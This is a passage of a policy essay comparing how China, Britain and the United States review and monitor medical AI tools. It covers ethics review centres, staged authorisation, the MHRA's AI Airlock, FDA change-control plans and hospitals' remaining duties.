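In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued general rules on research ethics, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*. These said that China should "explore" specialised and regional review centres. Under the 2026 measures, local authorities and ministries may set up such centres but are not required to.

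Two changes to the draft matter for medicine. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of misuse and abuse as well as intended use, while the final text mentions only the expected use. The narrower wording is worse, because a program built to summarise records may end up suggesting diagnoses. The final text improves on the draft by barring a service centre from carrying out both the first review of a project and its re-examination.

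### Three levels of review

An organisation's own ethics committee normally does the first review. Under the 2023 rules, organisations in medicine or AI must have a committee if their research involves sensitive ethical questions. The committee needs at least seven members, some from outside the organisation, and two-thirds of those present must support a decision. For AI projects, the committee must include experts in the technology, its applications, ethics and law. Neither set of rules reserves a seat for patients.

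A service centre does the review if the organisation has no committee or its committee can't do it. It can also train and advise. Its staff must include full-time specialists, which should help with the shortage of time and expertise that WHO found among volunteer committees.

Projects on a national list of high-risk activities also need expert re-examination, in which a panel checks whether the first review followed the rules and reached a reasonable conclusion. The committee or centre then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

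| Body | When it acts | Time allowed | Who supervises or organises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation's own committee | By default | 30 days | The organisation runs it; ministries and provincial authorities supervise |
| Service centre | No committee, or one that cannot do the work | 30 days | Provincial authority or ministry |
| Expert panel | After a listed project passes its first review | A further 30 days | Provincial authority or ministry, which can delegate the work to a service centre |

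Suppose a small company without a committee is developing a program that changes a diabetic patient's insulin dose without asking a doctor. The company hires a service centre, which has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. The program would probably be on the list, which includes highly autonomous decision systems for situations that put people's health at risk. The provincial authority would therefore convene a panel, which has another 30 days.

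If the program only suggested a dose for a doctor to approve, the company could argue that the program wasn't highly autonomous and avoid the panel. The Chinese list gives developers much the same reason to keep a doctor nominally involved as Panch and colleagues' proposal would, and Price's doubts about how well doctors check AI apply here too.

### The deadlines, and what counts as an emergency

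The 30 days are calendar days and begin when the committee or centre accepts the application. The committee or centre can extend the deadline in complex cases, and the measures set no maximum extension. An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal. If the appeal is well founded, the same committee or centre must decide again within seven working days.

If a model changes every three months, a 30-day review takes up a third of the time between versions, and the 60 days for a listed project take up two-thirds. The measures allow a simplified review of small changes that do not worsen the balance of risk and benefit. Two members can carry it out, but if they disagree, have doubts or want to refuse, the case goes to a full review. This is a sensible way to save time, although the measures set no shorter deadline for simplified reviews.

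There is also a procedure for public emergencies. It should normally take 72 hours, or 36 hours for the stage before an expert panel. It could get a new diagnostic model approved quickly in an epidemic, for example, but it isn't designed to stop a tool that has started to write the wrong doses.

Faults are covered by the rules on follow-up, which require the project's leader to report changes in risk promptly and allow the committee or centre to suspend or end the project. The measures set no deadline for the committee or centre to act on a report, and do not require it to warn others who use the same model. Without a report, the next scheduled check may be up to 12 months away, or six months for a listed project.

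Approval does not automatically carry over to other organisations. Organisations working on the same project may recognise one another's reviews, but the measures do not create a nationwide scheme like Uttley's "innovation passport".

### How far the measures reach into hospitals

The measures cover AI research, development "and other activities" that may endanger life and health, and they name medical institutions among the organisations responsible for review. Two of the three items on the high-risk list concern health: autonomous decision systems, and systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. A brain implant that uses AI to treat depression would presumably fall into the second category. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives the list in English.

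The measures clearly cover a hospital that develops its own sepsis alarm. It is less clear whether they cover one that buys a note-drafting program. The purchase might count as "other activities", but the application form has questions about research aims, algorithms and training data that a buyer may not be able to answer.

Local rules can go further than the national measures. *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), a guideline from Chongqing's science bureau (重庆市科学技术局), covers the supply and use of AI as well as its development. The national measures let ministries write rules for their own sectors, so the National Health Commission could extend review to the tools hospitals buy.

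A company may skip the expert panel if its generative AI service already goes through registration or approval under China's rules on generative AI and that process considers ethics. MIIT (工业和信息化部) says in its explanation of the measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), that this will reduce the burden on companies. A medical chatbot for the public might therefore avoid the panel, although it would still need the first review. The measures do not require the officials who register it to have clinical expertise.

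### A six-month pilot and two medical test bases

MIIT ran a pilot of the new system from 1 June to 30 November 2026. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, provinces were to nominate one or two cities each, set up review centres and conduct at least three expert re-examinations. The ministry also wanted a database of cases and a network through which cities, provinces and Beijing could share warnings. Such a network could let one hospital's discovery reach the others, which the measures do not provide for.

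In August the ministry said that several cities were taking part (姜, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). It does not appear to have published any results yet, and three cases per province would be too few to show whether different panels reach consistent decisions.

No ethics service centre devoted to health appears to be operating. The closest institutions are two state-backed test bases for medical AI, both dating from 2025. The Beijing base provides computing power, data and models, and tries to remove obstacles to cooperation between hospitals and companies, according to Beijing Municipal Health Commission's *From Laying a Solid Foundation to Empowerment and Efficiency Enhancement* (2026). The Shanghai base, led by Zhongshan Hospital, offers clinical validation. It presented nine medical applications in March 2026, according to City News Service's *National AI Application Pilot Base Unveils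 Phased Achievements to Boost Public Health* (2026).

These bases could do some of the work of an assurance laboratory, but they also exist to get medical AI into use. Neither is an ethics service centre under the measures, so for now ethical review of medical AI in China depends mainly on hospitals' own committees.

### A test of models, and a claim about committees

The most direct criticism of those committees comes from a May 2025 study of language models. In *BENCHMARKING ETHICAL AND SAFETY RISKS OF HEALTHCARE LLMs in China*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compiled 12,000 questions with reference answers from textbooks, policies and laws. Language models helped write the questions, and people checked the quality. Eleven of the 20 categories concerned ethics, such as privacy and consent, and nine concerned safety, such as drug doses. One question is about what an AI assistant should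 do if a family wants a doctor to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient.

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference answer or contained its essential reasoning. They put the models' general baseline score at 45%. Qwen 2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 42.7% at first and 50.8% after they trained it on 10,000 of the questions. DeepSeek, another Chinese model, improved by seven or eight percentage points.

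The models often disagreed with the reference answers, but the study did not measure how often they would harm a patient, because no doctor or patient used the answers. The score also combines plainly dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose for a child, with failures on questions where doctors themselves may disagree, such as how to respond to the family. The paper is also inconsistent in places. It calls fairness a remaining weakness because the models scored only 60% on it, but that is higher than Qwen's overall score after training. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, so their scores are a poor guide to the tools hospitals use now.

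Bian and colleagues also argue that hospital ethics committees have been slow to adapt and often treat AI projects as standard IT. They say AI researchers told them in interviews that a proposed AI system did not always get as rigorous a review as a new drug would. They also report that none of the institutions in their study had a comparable set of test questions. But they do not name the institutions or say how many people they interviewed, how they chose them or what they asked. Some of the paper's references are also wrong. The one for a Chinese government guideline on medical models leads to Korean guidelines on diabetes.

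The test cannot fill this gap, because Qwen would have scored 42.7% whether China's hospital committees were excellent or useless. A low score is a reason for hospitals to review a model carefully, but it is not evidence that they fail to do so.

The claim that ethics committees treat AI as IT may still be true. According to 张 (2026) in *AI与伦理*, Liu Junrong, who chairs the Chinese Medical Association's medical ethics branch, says that the competence of ethics committees varies widely between institutions. He wants committees that lack the relevant experts to at least hire independent advisers. But he is talking about new medical technology in general and does not say that committees treat AI as IT.

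Bian and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on simulated clinical questions before adopting it and after every update. A standing subcommittee would review minor updates as they arrived instead of waiting months for a meeting. Checking each update would suit generative models better than a yearly follow-up. A service centre could run the common tests for many hospitals, and each hospital could add questions about its own procedures and local language.

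### Authority from the state, and its price

An organisation whose project needs review is legally required to use a service centre if it has no competent committee. No such requirement ever existed for the American assurance laboratories. The government gives the centres the power to suspend projects, so they don't need a hospital manager's agreement or a vendor's goodwill to do so.

The government that oversees the centres also wants the AI industry to grow. The first article of the measures issued by MIIT, the industry ministry, lists the industry's healthy development as one of their purposes. Provincial authorities can set up a centre, supervise it and organise the expert panel that checks its work. A centre cannot both review and re-examine the same project, but two centres that answer to the same provincial department could still check each other's decisions. If the province has invested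 in the company under review, both centres may be under pressure to approve the project.

The pilot could add to this pressure, because MIIT promised high-performing regions publicity, favourable policies and funding. If MIIT judged performance by the number of completed reviews, a centre that spent months on a doubtful project would look worse than one that approved it in a week. The measures also leave open who pays the centres. If developers do, the centres will have the same reason to please their customers as America's independent research ethics boards have.

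Political priorities may affect what reviewers look for. The high-risk list also includes systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and CSET describes protecting the "Communist Party-led social order" as one aim of the draft. A centre could be much stricter about what a chatbot tells the public during an epidemic than about its dosing errors.

Outside critics might correct some of this, but they are often close to the state or to hospital management. CSET's translator notes that every Chinese "social organisation", a category that includes professional societies, must register with the government and has a Party or government body overseeing it. In Guangxi, the regional medical association's ethics branch elected a hospital's deputy Party secretary as its chair in summer 2026, according to 广西医学会 (2026). This is a single example, and Stanford's executives also sit on the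 committee that decides about their hospital's AI.

China's first national society for the ethics of science and technology held its founding meeting in November 2026. In *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, 刘 (2026) reported that the academic Jiang Xiaojuan told the meeting that technology was changing faster than the rules and that ethical principles lacked concrete measures. Jiang called for markets, society and citizens to share the work of governance, while the government controlled the most important problems.

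The government could make the centres more independent without giving up its authority over them. It could send expert re-examinations to a panel from another province, which would have less to gain from the project. It could also make centres publish their refusals and suspensions with the reasons, which the measures do not require. Hospitals elsewhere would learn about faulty tools, and outsiders could see whether a centre ever refused a company that its province had backed.

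## Central regulators that try to become faster

Supporters of local oversight tend to assume that central regulators cannot keep up with AI. The British and American regulators accept part of this criticism and are changing how they work. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that regulation rests on four assumptions, all of which AI will change significantly. The first, according to HTN, is that products take many years to develop. Britain now plans to explore allowing supervised use of promising models before they have full authorisation. The United States already approves some updates in advance.

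### The National Commission and its evidence

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is a hospital eye doctor, and his deputy, Henrietta Hughes, is a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The members were unpaid and the Commission was formally independent, but the MHRA supplied its secretariat. One of the recommendations was to give the MHRA more power, so the evidence behind the recommendations is worth checking.

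On 18 December 2025 the Commission asked for evidence through the MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025), which was open to anyone with an interest and received 761 responses. Of the respondents, 73% disagreed that the current rules are sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. The respondents chose themselves, and people who are content with the rules have less reason to reply, so this figure does not measure opinion among the public or clinicians.

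The result also gives little support to the argument from speed. HTN reports that 61% of respondents thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, and 65% wanted more done about monitoring after sale. Both groups were complaining that the regulator demands too little. If the MHRA simply asked for more evidence before sale, its decisions would probably become slower.

The Commission often says that more than 12,000 people contributed in some way, and the 761 responses are about 6% of that. The rest of the evidence included nationally representative polling by Ipsos and workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The workshop participants' top priority was accuracy, and they saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. The polling and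 workshops are better evidence of what the public wants than the 761 responses are, but they can't show how long the MHRA takes to deal with a faulty tool.

### Learner plates for new models

The best-known recommendation is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain must display. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits. If it proved safe and effective with real patients, it would receive fuller authorisation. This first stage could take place at hospitals that have shown they are "AI-ready", meaning they can supervise the model and collect the evidence.

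Suppose a company has a program that reads photographs of skin and advises a GP whether to refer the patient for suspected cancer. Five approved organisations each use it on 200 patients a month for six months, 6,000 cases in all, and a dermatologist checks every photograph. If the program makes no serious errors, the company has good evidence that such errors are rare, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,000. (With no errors in *n* cases, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*.) At one in 2,000, a million uses a year would produce 500 serious errors. Full authorisation should therefore come with continued monitoring, which the Commission also recommends.

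The organisations that qualify as AI-ready will probably be large and well staffed. Their results may be better than those of a small practice where nobody has time to question the tool's advice. Before allowing a tool everywhere, the MHRA could ask for each trial to include at least one ordinary site, with help from outside staff.

Frequent updates also make staged authorisation difficult. A model that changes every three months would go through two new versions during a six-month trial. The company could freeze the model until the trial ended, which would delay improvements, or keep updating it and end up with evidence about several different versions. Staged authorisation therefore needs rules about updates to work for such models.

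The scheme would also apply only to medical devices, so most note-drafting programs could still go straight into use without going through its stages. The Commission recommends updating the definition of a medical device to make clear which software it covers, and the new definition could matter more than the stages.

Many programs that count as devices also get little scrutiny. Manufacturers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, declare their own products compliant. The Commission found that many AI products enter the market this way and thinks some may need more oversight. ABHI, the trade association for British health technology companies, told the Commission that enforcement among self-declared products had been "especially low-visibility". An industry body would not normally exaggerate the need for enforcement, although honest companies benefit when the regulator catches careless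 rivals.

An approved body, usually a private company, generally checks devices in higher risk classes before sale, and Britain also accepts many devices that have passed the European Union's checks. So a faster MHRA would not by itself make every review faster.

### Monitoring, fines and the duties of hospitals

The Commission wants AI devices monitored for as long as they are in use. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and have a process for reporting when a device's performance declined. The MHRA would improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report side effects of medicines and problems with devices. The public could search for safety information about a particular device, including incidents in which it caused harm.

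Regular reports from manufacturers could help detect common faults sooner. But a manufacturer, like an assurance laboratory, depends on hospitals to learn what happened to patients. A program that flags suspected strokes can send the company a count of its alerts, but not a record of which patients had a stroke. A sudden change in the number of alerts would still be a useful warning, although it would not show whether the program had become worse or the patients had changed.

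The MHRA would also get stronger enforcement powers, including fines for manufacturers that break the law. Fines can speed up repairs if a company expects delay to cost more than the fix. They will not help much if the company doesn't know how to fix a generative model, which can happen when the fault comes from a foundation model that another company owns.

Hospitals would have more to do under what the Commission calls a "shared-responsibility model", which would give manufacturers, health care providers, professionals, regulators and other parts of the health system distinct duties. Contracts would state which risks the manufacturer controls and which the provider controls. The health departments would produce tools to help providers judge whether they are ready for a particular product. Providers would share their methods and, in return, get access to a collection of other providers'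 methods.

This division of labour is close to what the evidence on local and common faults supports, and it does not require regional ethics committees. It is less clear how a provider that fails its own readiness assessment would get help. Jennifer Dixon runs the Health Foundation, the charity that did much of the Commission's research. She said the "real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed.

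### What the government has agreed to

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, less than four weeks after the Commission published them. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the first steps are:

1. By December 2026, the MHRA is to issue draft guidance on how manufacturers may change AI devices after sale.
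2. In 2027 it will consult on which AI products count as devices and how to class them.
3. By spring 2027 the government will publish a plan with dates and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations.

The government's promise on staged authorisation is weaker, as it has said only that it will "explore" the idea (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). No tool has received staged authorisation yet, and the MHRA will not be able to impose new fines until the law provides for them.

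The plan will come out at least eighteen months after the Commission was created. The FDA took five years to get from its 2019 discussion paper to final guidance on planned changes. Britain may be faster, partly because it can learn from the American rules. But the MHRA wrote principles on planned changes with the American and Canadian regulators in October 2023, so it has already had three years to think about the subject.

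### The AI Airlock

The MHRA's AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and regulators test difficult cases together under supervision. It is meant to find where the rules for medical devices do not suit AI. Taking part does not give a product approval.

The MHRA chose five products for the pilot in December 2024 and completed the pilot before the Commission began work in September 2025. Three of the products used AI to write text or plan care. Philips's program drafted the impression in a radiology report, as did the tool that named the wrong leg at Radiology Partners. AutoMedica's program answered clinicians' questions from national clinical guidelines, and OncoFlow's helped to plan cancer treatment. The fourth product, from Lenus Health, predicted which patients with chronic lung disease were at risk of getting worse. The fifth, from Newton's Tree, monitored other companies'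 AI for drift.

A regulator would need to check the Philips and AutoMedica programs in different ways. A checker can compare an answer drawn from a guideline with the guideline itself and see, for example, that the program has left out an exception for pregnant patients. A radiology impression has no single correct wording, so the checker needs a list of errors that matter, such as the wrong side of the body or an omitted tumour, and a radiologist to look for them.

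The second phase involved seven more products, including one that drafts clinical notes, and ran alongside the Commission's inquiry. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, it dealt with three problems: how to define and test what a product is for, how to evaluate AI that analyses samples such as blood or tissue, and how to combine planned updates with monitoring after sale. A product's purpose is hardest to define for generative tools. A company may say that its program summarises records, but the program may well offer a diagnosis if a doctor asks for one. The company can instruct it to refuse, but then has to test whether it still refuses when doctors phrase the question differently.

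The main lesson on updates was that an approved plan must keep a device within its intended use. NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* adds that such plans must define clearly which changes are covered and which require a new submission. These conclusions came partly from a simulation workshop. They are informed judgements about how the rules should work, and do not show that planned updates get fixes to patients sooner.

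A third phase will test ways to monitor AI devices after they go into use. It opened for applications on the day of the government's response. Denniston called this putting the Commission's approach "into action from day one", according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). That description is generous, because the phase was only accepting applications at that point.

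The Airlock is a good way to improve rules, but it is small. It took twelve products in its first two phases, while NHS England lists 30 suppliers of transcription tools alone. The companies also volunteered, so the MHRA will have learned little about those that would rather avoid it. The scheme does not directly shorten any part of response time, though it could prevent years of delay if it stops the MHRA from writing guidance that doesn't work.

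### How the FDA approves updates in advance

Under a predetermined change control plan, an American manufacturer describes future changes to a device in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without submitting the new application that a significant change normally requires.

In an earlier, more radical pilot that began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple and Roche, the FDA explored quicker reviews for software makers that had shown they worked to high standards. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a system would need new legal authority. Congress did authorize change plans in December of that year. A central agency can therefore develop a faster method and still need legislation before using it widely.

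In its December 2024 final guidance on plans for changing AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers for three documents. The first describes the changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

### One X-ray tool under a change plan

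Take an invented program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The authorised version finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of other X-rays. The process could go like this:

1. The manufacturer lists two changes it expects to make. It wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, and to make the program work with two more brands of portable X-ray machine.
2. It sets the pass marks. A new version must still find at least 90% of collapsed lungs and must raise fewer false alarms than the authorised version. The test must use X-rays that played no part in training.
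3. The FDA reviews the plan and the device together, and authorises both.
4. A year later, the manufacturer retrains the model. The new version finds 91% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 7% of other X-rays, so it passes. The manufacturer records the results, updates the instructions for users and releases it.
5. The next version finds only 88%. It fails, and the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.
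6. The manufacturer then wants the program to detect pneumonia too. This is a new use, so it has to apply to the FDA again.

If a review takes six months, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the plan gets the improved version to patients six months sooner. The FDA keeps the same standard because it agreed on the test beforehand. But if each update only had to score within one percentage point of the previous version, eight quarterly updates could reduce the detection rate from 90% to 82% without any of them failing. Each version should therefore be compared with the one that the FDA authorised.

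The size of the test set also matters. If it contains 400 collapsed lungs, a version of the model that finds 88% of collapsed lungs on average has about a one in eight chance of scoring 90% or more by luck. A manufacturer that kept retraining the model and testing it on the same X-rays would eventually pass, so it needs a larger test set or new X-rays for each attempt.

A plan helps less with an unexpected fault, because the manufacturer can list only the changes it has thought of. But if the FDA cleared the device through the 510(k) route, the manufacturer generally needs no new clearance for a change that only restores it to its cleared specification. If an update makes the X-ray program miss collapsed lungs, the manufacturer should be able to go back to the previous version quickly. It will probably take longer to notice that the program has begun to miss them.

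The FDA's guidance also allows a plan to include updates that differ from site to site. The X-ray program could be adjusted to each hospital's machines, which would deal with one of the main objections to central approval. But a hundred hospitals might then run a hundred slightly different versions. Hospitals would learn less from a fault found at another hospital, and somebody at each one would have to check that its version had passed its tests.

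### Why open-ended generative models fit poorly

Now suppose the device is a generative assistant that answers any question a doctor asks about a patient and suggests treatments. Its manufacturer wants to replace the underlying language model with a newer one. This single change could alter every answer the assistant gives.

Testers of the X-ray program need to count two kinds of error, whereas the assistant can be wrong about any drug or disease. The manufacturer could divide its work into 200 topics and ask 300 questions on each. If a doctor spent two minutes marking each of the 60,000 answers, one round of testing would take 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Another AI model could do most of the marking, but the manufacturer would then have to show that it marks reliably. Testing fewer topics takes less time, but makes the manufacturer more likely to miss that an update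 has improved advice on heart disease while making children's doses worse.

Many modern AI systems are also probabilistic, as MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes. The manufacturer would therefore have to ask important questions several times to see how much the answers vary, which would add to the cost.

If a manufacturer rents its language model from another company, that company may change the model or withdraw the old version before the tests are done. A contract that keeps the old version available for, say, a year would help, but a small manufacturer may find one hard to get.

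These problems come more from the assistant's breadth than from its ability to generate text. A program that only drafts radiology impressions could have a workable plan, with maximum rates for omitted findings, invented findings and left-right errors. Manufacturers can make generative tools easier to regulate by making them do less, but many doctors want these tools because they can ask them anything. The Commission says that assessing changes before sale will become "more difficult and impractical" as devices become more adaptive. It still recommends planned changes, together with monitoring, which seems right for narrow tools. For a general assistant, regulators would have to rely mostly on the monitoring.

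### Warnings between countries

In June 2025 the MHRA became the first national regulator to join the Global Regulatory Network run by HealthAI, the non-profit behind the planned international early-warning system. Members are also meant to share information about how AI tools perform in practice. If one regulator found that an update had made a stroke detector miss small bleeds, the others could check whether hospitals in their countries used the same version.

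According to ABHI, Britain and the EU have no effective or formal way to systematically share what they learn about devices after sale, and they use different reporting forms. A hospital in Lyon could report a fault in a program also used in Leeds without the MHRA hearing about it from its European counterparts. A voluntary network would spread such warnings faster only if its members include the countries where faults first appear and identify products and versions in the same way.

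### What still needs someone on site

The measures shorten different parts of response time, and all of them leave work for hospitals.

| Measure | Part of response time it could shorten | Work left for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Staged authorisation | Detection, at the supervised sites | Check the tool's output and record errors |
| Continuous monitoring | Detection of common faults | Find out what actually happened to patients |
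| Stronger MHRA powers | Deciding, and action by the manufacturer | Stop using the tool in the meantime |
| Change control plans | Action, if the repair is in the plan | Test the update on local equipment |
| AI Airlock | None directly | Help to try out the methods |
| HealthAI's network | Spreading warnings between countries | Work out whether the warning applies |

ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that good practice on the wards depends on local knowledge and judgement that regulation cannot supply. ai@cam is the University of Cambridge's AI programme, and its chair, Neil Lawrence, led the Commission's working group on technology. So even people who helped design the central reforms do not expect them to replace local work.

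A hospital that receives a warning about version 4.2 of a program must know whether it has the program, which version is running and which departments use it. Without an up-to-date list, staff may have to phone around the hospital to find out before they can act on the warning.

The hospital also needs a way to manage without the tool. If an alarm for collapsed lungs fails, radiologists can go back to reading X-rays in the order they arrive, although urgent cases will wait longer. Managing without the software is harder if the hospital has reorganised itself around it. A hospital that has let its medical typists go because a program drafts the letters will need someone else to write them before it can safely obey an order to switch the program off.
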